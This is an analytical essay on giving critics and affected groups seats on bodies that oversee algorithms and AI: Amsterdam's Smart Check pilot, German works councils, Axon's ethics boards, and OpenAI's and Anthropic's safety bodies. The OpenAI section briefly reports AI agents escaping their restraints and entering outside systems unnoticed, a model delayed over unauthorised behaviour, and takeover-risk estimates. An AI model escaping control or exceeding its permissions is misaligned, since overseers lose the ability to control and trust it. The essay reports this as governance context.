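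To correct the model, the developers retrained it, giving less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation and more to cases in which one had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap between the two groups, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. In the city's own tests, the new version was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

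### The council that said stop

The Participation Council had up to 15 members under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the city ordinance that set out its powers. The ordinance reserved at least a third of the seats for welfare recipients, and most of the rest went to organisations that represented them. The council could give advice whether or not the city asked for it. The city's executive had to weigh that advice but could reject it.

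City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said the members wanted to know whether it would help or hurt them. Their comments led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age. After two more meetings the members were still not convinced, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that checking everyone this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a city website.

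The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system. But the council had proposed changes that the developers thought worth making, which suggests that its members were still listening.

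The elected city councillors had even less say. They learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. In *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for the model, the city claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

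De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have struggled to justify a pilot with so much bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the objectors foresee the failure?

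The council's letter objected to the pilot largely on principle, because even a perfect model would have put every applicant's data through a fraud check to catch a few people. Van der Vliet also told the journalists that the risk of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot. She said this after the pilot had failed, but the worry was not new, since the council's earlier comments had led the developers to remove variables that might discriminate.

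The council used its 3% figure to make a different argument, but when fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate model can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of 1,600 applications, 48 would be fraudulent, and the model would catch about 38 of them. It would also flag about 155 innocent people, so four out of five flags would be wrong. Smart Check also looked for errors, which are more common than fraud, but it had a similar weakness. More than half of the cases it learned from had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the score for triggering an investigation too low, which would explain the extra flags.

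Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights campaigner who advised the city informally, came closer to a prediction when he warned that adjusting the model for migrants as a whole might leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The journalists did find a bias the city had not looked for, against applicants with children. But nobody seems to have predicted that the model would become biased against Dutch applicants, and Lighthouse Reports could not easily explain why it did.

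If the council had been able to veto the project in March 2022, it would have saved some of the money and spared the people whom the pilot investigated for no reason. But opponents who can only stop a new system cannot fix the old one, and the city would not have gone on to test its caseworkers for bias in the same way. Van der Vliet said her group had always known that the old process discriminated, but the city had not measured it. After ending the pilot, the city went back to that process and repeatedly postponed a promised report on its biases.

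The city also abolished the council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024). The executive had proposed this about two weeks after the pilot ended. The timing is grounds for suspecting a connection, but the decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and the council may well have been working badly.

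Its successor can also only advise. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the executive chose all the first members, whereas it had appointed members of the old council on that council's nomination. Former members cannot join, which the city says gives other people a turn, but the rule also excluded everyone who had learned from Smart Check how to question an algorithm. Later that year, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened the new council to experts and volunteers who neither receive welfare nor represent recipients. It also set a target of at least six places for recipients and their representatives.

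In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, city staff now present the old council's work as an example for other projects. They call its input "valuable" and mention that the city discontinued the algorithm, but leave out that the council had asked for this.

### How rarely developers ask the people affected

Unlike many AI developers, Amsterdam at least consulted people its system would affect. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who build AI systems, mostly about one specific system each, and interviewed ten of them. Typical end users had been involved in 58% of cases and outside domain experts in 23%. While 32% of respondents said their system affected people who would not use it, only 11% had involved such people. So at least about two-thirds of the developers who knew they were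 affecting non-users had not involved them.

Developers who expected a system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. When they did bring in outsiders, they usually had them try a prototype (42%) or test how easy the product was to use (41%), by which time someone had already decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or the people it affected. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers responded only to the possible bad publicity.

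Kallina and colleagues recruited most of their respondents through a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The people who agreed to an interview probably cared more than most about consulting outsiders, which suggests that ordinary practice is no better than they described.

Officers use police software, while defendants are affected by it without using it. A vendor that followed common practice would test the software with officers, ask a lawyer whether it was legal, and never speak to anyone accused in a report.

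### When employees have to agree

Employees often both use an AI system and are affected by it. German law lets employees elect a works council in workplaces with at least five employees, and on some subjects the employer can't act without the council's consent. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a works council, but these include most large firms.

Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, these subjects include the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted this to cover any device that can monitor them, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 it applied the rule to an ordinary spreadsheet program used to record attendance. Most workplace AI keeps some record of who used it and when, so the rule usually covers it too. If an employer introduces such a system without agreement,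 the works council can ask a labour court to stop it.

Works council members are ordinary employees, and few can judge a machine-learning model. Councils have long been able to call in an outside expert at the employer's expense, but they used to have to show that they needed one. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the person and the fee, and a court decides if they can't. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a budget for its work and for training its members, but no comparable right to an expert.

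The right to refuse does not cover every use of AI. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used it in a web browser through their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they typed and had no new means of monitoring them. An employer might therefore avoid negotiations by keeping a tool off its own systems, even if that gives it less control over confidential information.

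### What happens in a deadlock

If the works council and the employer can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If they can't, a court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss it again and then vote with the chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, though a court can overturn it if the board has exceeded its discretion.

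The works council can make the employer justify the system to a neutral person, but it has no absolute veto. That person may approve the system over the council's objections or attach conditions, such as a ban on using the data to discipline anyone. Unlike San Francisco's police, the employer can't use the system until the dispute is settled, so it has a reason to offer concessions before the dispute reaches the neutral person.

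A similar procedure in Amsterdam might have avoided both the city's decision and an outright refusal. A neutral chair could have let the city run Smart Check on new applications without acting on the results, as it had in earlier tests. That would probably have revealed the same faults before the results led to any investigations. The council might still have seen this compromise as a defeat, since it doesn't answer the objection that the city should not profile welfare applicants at all.

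### Do works councils slow AI down?

Employers complain that works councils delay new technology, and some survey evidence supports this. Using 2016 survey data, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that German workplaces with a works council had significantly less digital technology than those without one. But works councils seemed to encourage digital technology where many employees did physically demanding work, perhaps because employees welcome machines that do the heavy lifting, even if they resist ones that count their keystrokes.

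By contrast, a 2023 study by Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and to use AI software for analysing data. Both results may be right, because representatives in many of these countries have weaker rights than a German works council. Neither study establishes cause, because well-run firms may be more likely to have both good staff relations and modern equipment. The data in both studies also predate ChatGPT.

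How much AI a firm adopts is a poor measure of what its works council achieves, since the council may succeed by changing how managers use a system. Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady described in 2023 how worker representatives in German and Norwegian service companies negotiated limits on management by algorithm. Those limits would not show up in a survey that only recorded whether the companies used such software.

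A right of consent protects the people who hold it, and their interests can conflict with those of other affected groups. German police officers have staff councils, which have similar rights under separate laws. If their department bought report-writing software, a staff council would probably object to a log of which officer had used it on which recording, because managers could use the log to monitor officers. California's public defenders asked for such a log. A board that included officers and public defenders might agree to keep the log but open it only when a defendant disputes a report. If only the officers had to consent, they could negotiate to drop the log, and no one in the negotiations would have a reason to object.

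## Have AI companies put opponents on their safety committees?

German law gives works councils their powers, but AI companies usually set up safety committees by choice, and the company or its directors pick the members. Some companies have still picked likely opponents. Axon, which sells the report-writing software Draft One, has the longest record of doing so.

### Who joined Axon's ethics board and who refused

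Axon set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and chose the first members itself. Police Magazine's *Axon Launches Artificial Intelligence Ethics Board for Public Safety* (2018) names eight, including a sheriff, a police chief, a civil liberties technologist and Barry Friedman, the law professor who runs the Policing Project.

Axon had also invited civil rights campaigners, but most of them declined. In April 2018, 42 organisations sent the board an open letter, including the ACLU, the NAACP and New York's Legal Aid Society, which employs public defenders. They wanted the board to treat real-time face recognition on body cameras as "categorically unethical", and said the board's work would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed neighbourhoods. In the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), which reprints the letter, the members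 wrote that they regretted the absence of the people who had turned Axon down.

Some campaigners had objected to signing a non-disclosure agreement. Members could discuss a product only after Axon released it, and if Axon dropped it, they had to keep the details confidential. So if members talked Axon out of a bad idea early on, the public might never hear about it.

Critics of policing later joined Axon's AI ethics board. In 2019 Axon appointed Mecole Jordan, who ran a coalition of community and religious groups (Police Magazine's *Axon Expands AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board with New Members*, 2019). Chris Harris, who had campaigned in Texas against spending on police and prisons, joined in 2020 (Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI ethics board diversity with three new members*). Jennifer Lynch, EFF's surveillance litigation director, also sat on the board in a personal capacity,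 although EFF had signed the 2018 letter.

Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. It also gave the Policing Project $20,000 towards organising the board's work. The members could not block a product, but Axon had promised to consult them before launching anything that raised ethical concerns, and to explain how its algorithms worked and what data had gone into them. The members reported in 2019 that Axon had answered all their requests for information.

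### Axon takes advice on face recognition

In June 2019 all 11 members, including those from the police, advised Axon against putting face recognition on body cameras. They thought the technology was too unreliable to justify ethically, and said Axon should at least wait until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and genders. Axon agreed, and Friedman applauded the company in Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying the company would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time".

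This was a success for an advisory board, but the advice was fairly easy to follow. Axon had told the members that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. Camera batteries were also too weak to scan faces throughout an officer's shift. Axon did give up the chance to offer something police departments wanted.

The board's advice was also milder than the campaigners' demand. The 42 organisations had said that no safeguard could make real-time face recognition on body cameras acceptable, while the board left open whether it could ever be ethical. The milder position probably made it easier for police chiefs to sign the report and for Axon to accept it. It also allowed Axon to return to face recognition later and argue that the technology had improved.

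### Nine resignations over a Taser drone

The board also spent more than a year considering a drone that could fire a Taser. Axon proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the members voted 8–4 against the trial, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they worked out what controls a responsible trial would need.

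In late May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras. The board had never considered drones as a way to stop mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the members, which Axon had promised to do.

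Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Axon paused the project the same day. Only eight members had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine must have supported it. The resignations were about more than whether police should ever have a Taser drone. The nine wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time Axon had also broken its promise to ask for their advice.

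Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. In April 2023 the company said it still saw opportunities to put "less-lethal" weapons on robots, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for police and military use. Axon said in its 2022–23 annual report that it had not shipped a Taser drone to anyone.

### The new council and the return of face recognition

In September 2022 Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists its members, who have included two Americans who had been in prison, a mother whose son had died from gun violence, and a civil rights lawyer. The council had more people from affected groups than the old board, which brought it closer to what the 42 organisations had asked for in 2018. But The Markup found that an Axon executive led it, and its job is narrower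 than the old board's because it reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year.

Axon released Draft One in 2024, two years after most of the old board had left. In 2019 the members had urged Axon to build audit trails into its products so that outsiders could see how police used them. Draft One makes that harder because it doesn't keep its first draft. The members had also found that they needed to review a product before Axon began designing it, because changes soon became too expensive.

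In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras worn by about 50 officers in Edmonton, Canada. The cameras looked for 7,065 people, 6,341 with a police warning for something like violence or carrying weapons and 724 with a warrant for a serious crime. The officers did not learn of matches on the street, and reviewers checked them afterwards. Axon's chief executive argues in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) that the technology has become much more accurate. He says Axon drew on "insights" from its new council, but does not say whether the council supported the trial.

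Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations and that neither a vendor nor the police should make such a decision alone. Axon admitted to the AP that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board had set equal accuracy across races as one of its conditions in 2019, so Axon had not clearly met that condition.

Local oversight didn't stop the trial either. Edmonton's police commission had looked at the plan in September and did not object. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial, and warned that she had not approved it. The police replied that they only had to submit the assessment. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* adds that a fault stopped the matching for a week, and that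 the police were due to report on the trial before going further.

The board's advice kept, or helped keep, face recognition off Axon's cameras for about six and a half years, even though the board had no power to refuse anything. Fewer people may have suffered from mistaken matches as a result. But when Axon changed its mind, most of the people who had set the conditions were no longer on the board to say whether Axon had met them.

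### Google's council lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Google chose the members, planned four meetings that year, and gave the council no power to stop a product.

One of the members was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment, mainly because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Some also objected to a member who ran a drone company. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, whom Google had also named, said he would not take part. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

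Google had invited someone who disagreed with many of its employees, but that didn't make her an opponent of its AI products. Her critics thought she opposed people whom those products might harm. A company that promises to include "critics" hasn't specified what they should be critical of. Naming the role, as New York does by reserving a seat for a public defence lawyer, makes the member's purpose clear, though people could still argue about the person chosen.

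The employees had no seats on the council, but they ended it in nine days because Google depended on them.

### A critic on OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more power than Axon's board had. The first version, in May 2024, included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September OpenAI reorganised it without him, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former lawyer for Sony. They were all OpenAI directors and reported to the full board. Managers had to brief them on safety tests before a major release, and together with the full board they could delay the release, according to The Decoder.

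When OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit foundation in October 2025, it told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could demand safety measures, including halting a release. Kolter later declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. He had helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback while working at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and founded a research group on AI risk. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that he joined after AI agents broke out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers noticing.

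In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that people could permanently lose control of AI systems, which he thought could kill most people. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He said that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

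Christiano is an opponent in the sense that his dissent is genuine and his stated views make him more likely than most directors to argue against a release. But he joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger, and unlike a public defender, he has no outside clients. He resembles the adviser in Che and Kartik's model, whose disagreement gives them a reason to look for evidence.

But OpenAI's board chose him. It could pick a critic it expected to get on with, and it may be able to replace him if it tires of his objections. His presence also gives OpenAI credibility, even if he says he doesn't endorse the company, much as defence lawyers gave credibility to New York's forensic commission.

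He does not seem to have softened so far. In November he told an interviewer that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft, which he thought would take months to fix, perhaps a year. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view.

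### What the committee may not be able to stop

Christiano worries mainly about the work companies do before a release. If AI systems take over AI research, he wrote, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. A model could contribute to this inside OpenAI without being released. The committee also oversees safety during development, but its best-known power is to delay releases. A member could win every vote on a release without preventing a danger that he thinks lies in training.

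The one prominent delay since he joined came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour.

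The delay came 19 days after Christiano's appointment, but NPR does not credit the committee with it. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, amid pressure on the whole industry. The committee may have asked for the delay, managers may have acted because they expected it to ask, or they may have decided without considering the committee.

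The committee depends on employees to tell it what is going wrong. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In a letter to the committee and two of the company's other safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed company norms when working with outsiders. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise of close access for independent evaluators such as METR, which has also reviewed Anthropic's risk claims. This is only their side of the dispute. But if employees become more cautious, Christiano will find it harder to learn about hazards that managers leave out of their briefings.

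Directors can also have a formal power and be unable to enforce their decision, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors soon left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, later joined the safety committee. A formal right to halt a release could be hard to use without staff support. A critic who wanted to stop a release might have more of that support now, since 394 OpenAI employees have signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

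### The advisers who opposed an erotic ChatGPT

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has no comparable power. The company chose its members, mostly researchers in psychology, mental health and how people use technology. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company says the council will advise it and ask questions, but adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Some members had already helped word the messages ChatGPT sends parents when a teenager seems to be in distress.

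A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council in October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, all the members opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had already told the members that it meant to go ahead. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT.

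The worry about children had a factual basis. At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

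In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely, though it still intended to release it at some point. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and also cited technical problems and internal concerns. The council may have strengthened those concerns, but OpenAI had carried on for weeks after hearing the council's objections, and the faulty age checks were reason enough to wait.

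The eight council members opposed the product because of what they knew about dependence and teenagers, though OpenAI had not chosen them as opponents. Reserving a seat for a likely opponent would have added little, since the council was already unanimous. The members had no binding vote, and OpenAI had decided on the product before consulting them.

### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

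Anthropic gives a group of outsiders power over its directors, but not over its products. Under the arrangement it described in 2023, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. They can appoint and remove some of its directors, and the number they control rises to a majority within four years. If the directors ignored a serious danger, the trustees could eventually replace them. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

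Anthropic looked for trustees with experience in areas such as national security, public policy and international development. The trustees are independent, but none of them has to be a critic. The first five did include Christiano, who left in 2024 to work for the US government. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another senior employee decided whether safeguards were good enough for a release, and informed the directors and the trust. A trustee could argue against a release, but her formal power was over who sat on the board.

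The members of Google DeepMind's safety councils may disagree strongly, but they work for the company whose models they review. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against Google's AI principles, and co-founder Shane Legg leads a second council on the risks of very advanced AI. Under the company's 2025 safety framework, councils like these review the plan for a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability.

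In 2016, DeepMind appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its health business. Julian Huppert, a former British member of parliament known for defending civil liberties, led the panel. The reviewers could commission their own audits and publish what they found, and they did both. The panel ended in 2018, when Google took over the health team.

### Which objections changed a company's plans

Axon and OpenAI provide four known cases in which outside members objected to something a company wanted or might have wanted to do.

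| Objection | What members could do | What the company did next | Other reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on Axon's cameras, 2019 | Advise | Agreed, then began a field trial in 2025 | No such product under way, weak batteries |
| Small trial of a Taser drone, spring 2022 | Advise | Announced a much larger plan | None known |
| Taser drones in schools, June 2022 | Resign | Paused the same day | Public criticism |
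| Erotic mode for ChatGPT, January 2026 | Advise | Carried on, then postponed it in March | Faulty age checks, staff concerns, other priorities |

Advice had an immediate effect only when the company had little to lose by taking it. Resignation got the fastest result, and it put more pressure on Axon than the 8–4 vote because it was public and embarrassing. But members can resign only once. When Axon bought a drone maker a year later, the nine who had resigned could criticise it from outside, but they no longer saw its plans in advance or had any promise of consultation.

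A member with a binding vote could help block a deployment, rather than only advise against it or resign. OpenAI's committee comes closest to giving members such a vote, but it has published no voting record, and nobody outside the company knows whether it has ever refused a release. Former members of Axon's board revealed how they had voted on the drone trial, so outsiders could see that the company had gone against a clear majority.

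These few cases are also not a fair sample. Reporters find out about committees when members resign or somebody leaks, while agreements that keep failed products secret can hide a committee's successes. The accounts of the Taser drone come largely from people who resigned over it. Outsiders know about the vote on erotica only from the Journal's investigation, and if nobody had talked to the newspaper, OpenAI would have seemed to be busy with other products.

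## Who should hold the seat, and with what powers?

Axon and OpenAI chose their own critics, and most of those critics could only advise. A city or legislature that reserved a seat by law could give its holder more independence and power, but it would first have to decide why it wanted an opponent on the board. An opponent who is there to find mistakes in a vendor's tests needs skill, time and access to the files much more than a vote. Her vote matters a great deal, however, if she is there because people should be able to resist a system that governs them. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) argues that lawmakers can't design participation well until they know what it is for.

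### The case for people the system governs

In *To Democratize Algorithms*, the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe argues that the trouble with algorithms in public services is that the people most affected have too little power. She argues that officials mistake the problem for a lack of public discussion, so they encourage openness and debate. She thinks public debate can make the problem worse by building trust in a system that goes on harming those people.

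An earlier article, *The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms?* (Okidegbe, 2022), is about software that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if a judge releases him before trial. According to Jessica Eaglin's review in the online journal Jotwell, Okidegbe wants local commissions to have power over whether such software is used at all. The commissioners would be Black people with some direct experience of incarceration or crime, and the rules would have to stop technical experts from dominating them. Eaglin notes that judges might resist a tool that residents built, and that some residents might object too because they want judges to treat each defendant as an individual.

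Simonson, in *Police Reform Through a Power Lens*, makes a similar case about policing in general. She argues that policing has taken political influence away from poor Black, Latino and Indigenous neighbourhoods, so giving them power over the police repairs some of the damage. She adds that the state should not keep any group in an inferior position, and that a democracy needs people who can challenge those in charge of them.

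None of these reasons depends on the new members making better decisions. *By Any Means*, a published reply to Simonson, objects that changing who makes policy and changing the policy are separate goals, and that achieving one may do nothing for the other. Simonson accepts that residents could use their control to ask for more policing. A campaigner might win a seat for people with arrest records, hoping they would stop the report-writing software, only for them to approve it. The seat would still have worked by Simonson's standard, but it might not have prevented any harmful approvals.

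Sahoo and colleagues argue that affected communities can improve decisions because they know how a system is used in practice and which harms matter most. But they may not know how often a harm occurs. A man misquoted in a police report probably can't say whether this happens in 2% of reports or 6%.

### Who can speak for an affected group

Reformers don't agree on who counts as affected. Campaigners in Nashville won a referendum that reserved places on a police oversight board for people from economically distressed areas, which the campaigners defined on a map. Other groups look for people who have been arrested or whose relatives have. Simonson says there is "no one perfect definition", and that any definition would leave someone out. The Nashville map could include a shopkeeper who wants more patrols and exclude a man who is often stopped by the police but lives one street outside the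 line.

People who fit the same definition can also want different things, which is a reason to give a group two seats if the board has room. Two members who disagree openly tell the board more than one member who claims that the whole group agrees with her.

An organisation that claims to represent a group may have other loyalties. *The Institutional Design of Community Control* (Rahman and Simonson, 2020) describes contracts in which property developers promise jobs or parks to the neighbourhood where they want to build. Developers funded some of the "community" groups that took part in these deals. A software vendor could likewise fund a neighbourhood safety group at little cost. A city can require organisations to name their donors before they nominate anyone, and can ask whether the group's members can replace a representative who ignores them.

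Some harms have no particular group of victims. If a company releases a general-purpose model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, almost anyone could be a patient harmed by the attack. Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* addresses a similar problem with the algorithms that determine what people see on social media and search engines. He argues that all citizens have comparable interests in a healthy public debate, so randomly chosen citizens should govern these algorithms.

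But a random citizen is not a likely opponent. For a board that reviews general-purpose models, it may be better to choose people whose jobs would make them deal with the consequences, as public defenders must deal with police reports. One candidate would be a hospital's head of computer security, who would have no reason to block a model that didn't affect her work, such as one that was only better at writing poetry.

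### Choosing the member

An applicant that chooses its own opponent can pick a mild one. It may also share more information with an opponent it trusts, and Axon's board did get the information it asked for. But outsiders can't tell whether a quiet opponent is satisfied or would have stayed quiet anyway.

A government can appoint a board member the applicant would not, but it may want the deployment as much as the applicant does. When Detroit voted in 2016 on how residents should negotiate with developers, a coalition of local groups proposed that neighbourhoods form their own councils, bargain directly and sue if a developer broke its promises. Officials, unions and the chamber of commerce said this would deter investment. Voters chose the city's version, which created advisory councils, and the coalition complained that the city would hand-pick the councils' members.

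Oakland found a compromise when it redeveloped an old army base. The mayor appoints all 11 members of the commission that monitors the developers' promises on local hiring, but a city ordinance requires five to come from named community organisations and coalitions, two from unions, two from the city and two from the developer. The mayor can remove members only for cause, which gives them more protection than the rules in Texas gave the defence lawyer who chaired the forensic commission. By 2015 more than 60% of the new workforce came from nearby areas, according to the Port of Oakland, though Rahman and Simonson don't show how much of that was due to the commission.

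A group can most easily choose its own representative when it already has an organisation. A public defender's office can name a lawyer and replace her if she stops being useful, but people under arrest have no organisation through which to do this.

A lottery can fill seats without relying on an organisation. Aytac would give each of the largest platforms a board of 51 citizens, drawn at random to match the population's main characteristics. They would serve for three years, with a third replaced each year. Nobody can lobby to get onto such a board, and members can't seek re-election, so they have less reason to please anyone.

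However, a small board chosen by lot could easily miss the people most affected. Suppose the police have arrested 5% of a city's adults in the past few years. A board of nine random adults would include none of them 63% of the time, while a board of 51 would miss them about 7% of the time. A city with a nine-member board could fill one seat by lot from among people with recent arrests and let the public defender's office fill another. The board would then have members who knew how a false report affects a person and a court case.

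### Pay, expertise and conflicts of interest

Aytac would pay his citizens well, because otherwise mostly wealthy people could afford to serve. The same applies to a reserved seat. If a public defender spends ten hours on each application and the board hears 30 a year, the work takes 300 hours, or about a sixth of a full-time job. The city should pay her office to cover her cases, and should commit the money for her whole term so that nobody can cut it because of how she voted. Meta did something like this for its Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, by putting several years' funding into a trust.

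Requirements for expertise can exclude the people a seat is meant for. In Oakland, campaigners wanted the police oversight board to give priority to people with criminal records. Officials asked for "relevant experience", which people with records have often had no chance to gain. A member who has been arrested brings experience that a statistician can't be taught, and the board can hire someone to explain error rates to that member.

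Hired experts bring their own opinions, though. Aytac would have each of the country's ten largest political parties appoint one expert to each citizen board, and have rival experts question each other in front of the citizens. He thinks laypeople can judge these exchanges by who reasons clearly and can answer objections. That seems too optimistic, since a good speaker can do both and still be wrong. It would help if the opponent could choose one of the experts, much as German works councils can bring in an adviser when their employer introduces AI. In *Voices In, Voices Out*, Kaminski concludes that none of the laws she examined adequately provides the openness and expertise that affected people would need.

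The interest that qualifies an opponent for the seat shouldn't count as a conflict of interest, just as a prisoner's shouldn't when he sits on a research ethics committee. Her financial ties should count, including both her own income and her organisation's donors.

### What one vote is worth

Suppose the public defender always votes no on a board of nine, and each of the other eight members approves an application with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. Approval takes five votes. Her vote changes the result only when exactly four of the other eight approve, because a yes from her would then have made five. There are 70 ways to pick four members out of eight, so the probability that her vote changes the result is 70 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁴, or 13.6%. The table also shows this probability if approval takes six votes, or if the other members are more likely to approve.

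| Votes needed to approve | Her vote decides if the others approve with probability 0.7 | Her vote decides if they approve with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 13.6% | 0.5% |
| Six of nine | 25.4% | 3.3% |

On a board that favors most applications, her vote would decide roughly one in 200. If the city raised the threshold to six votes, her vote would decide roughly one in 30.

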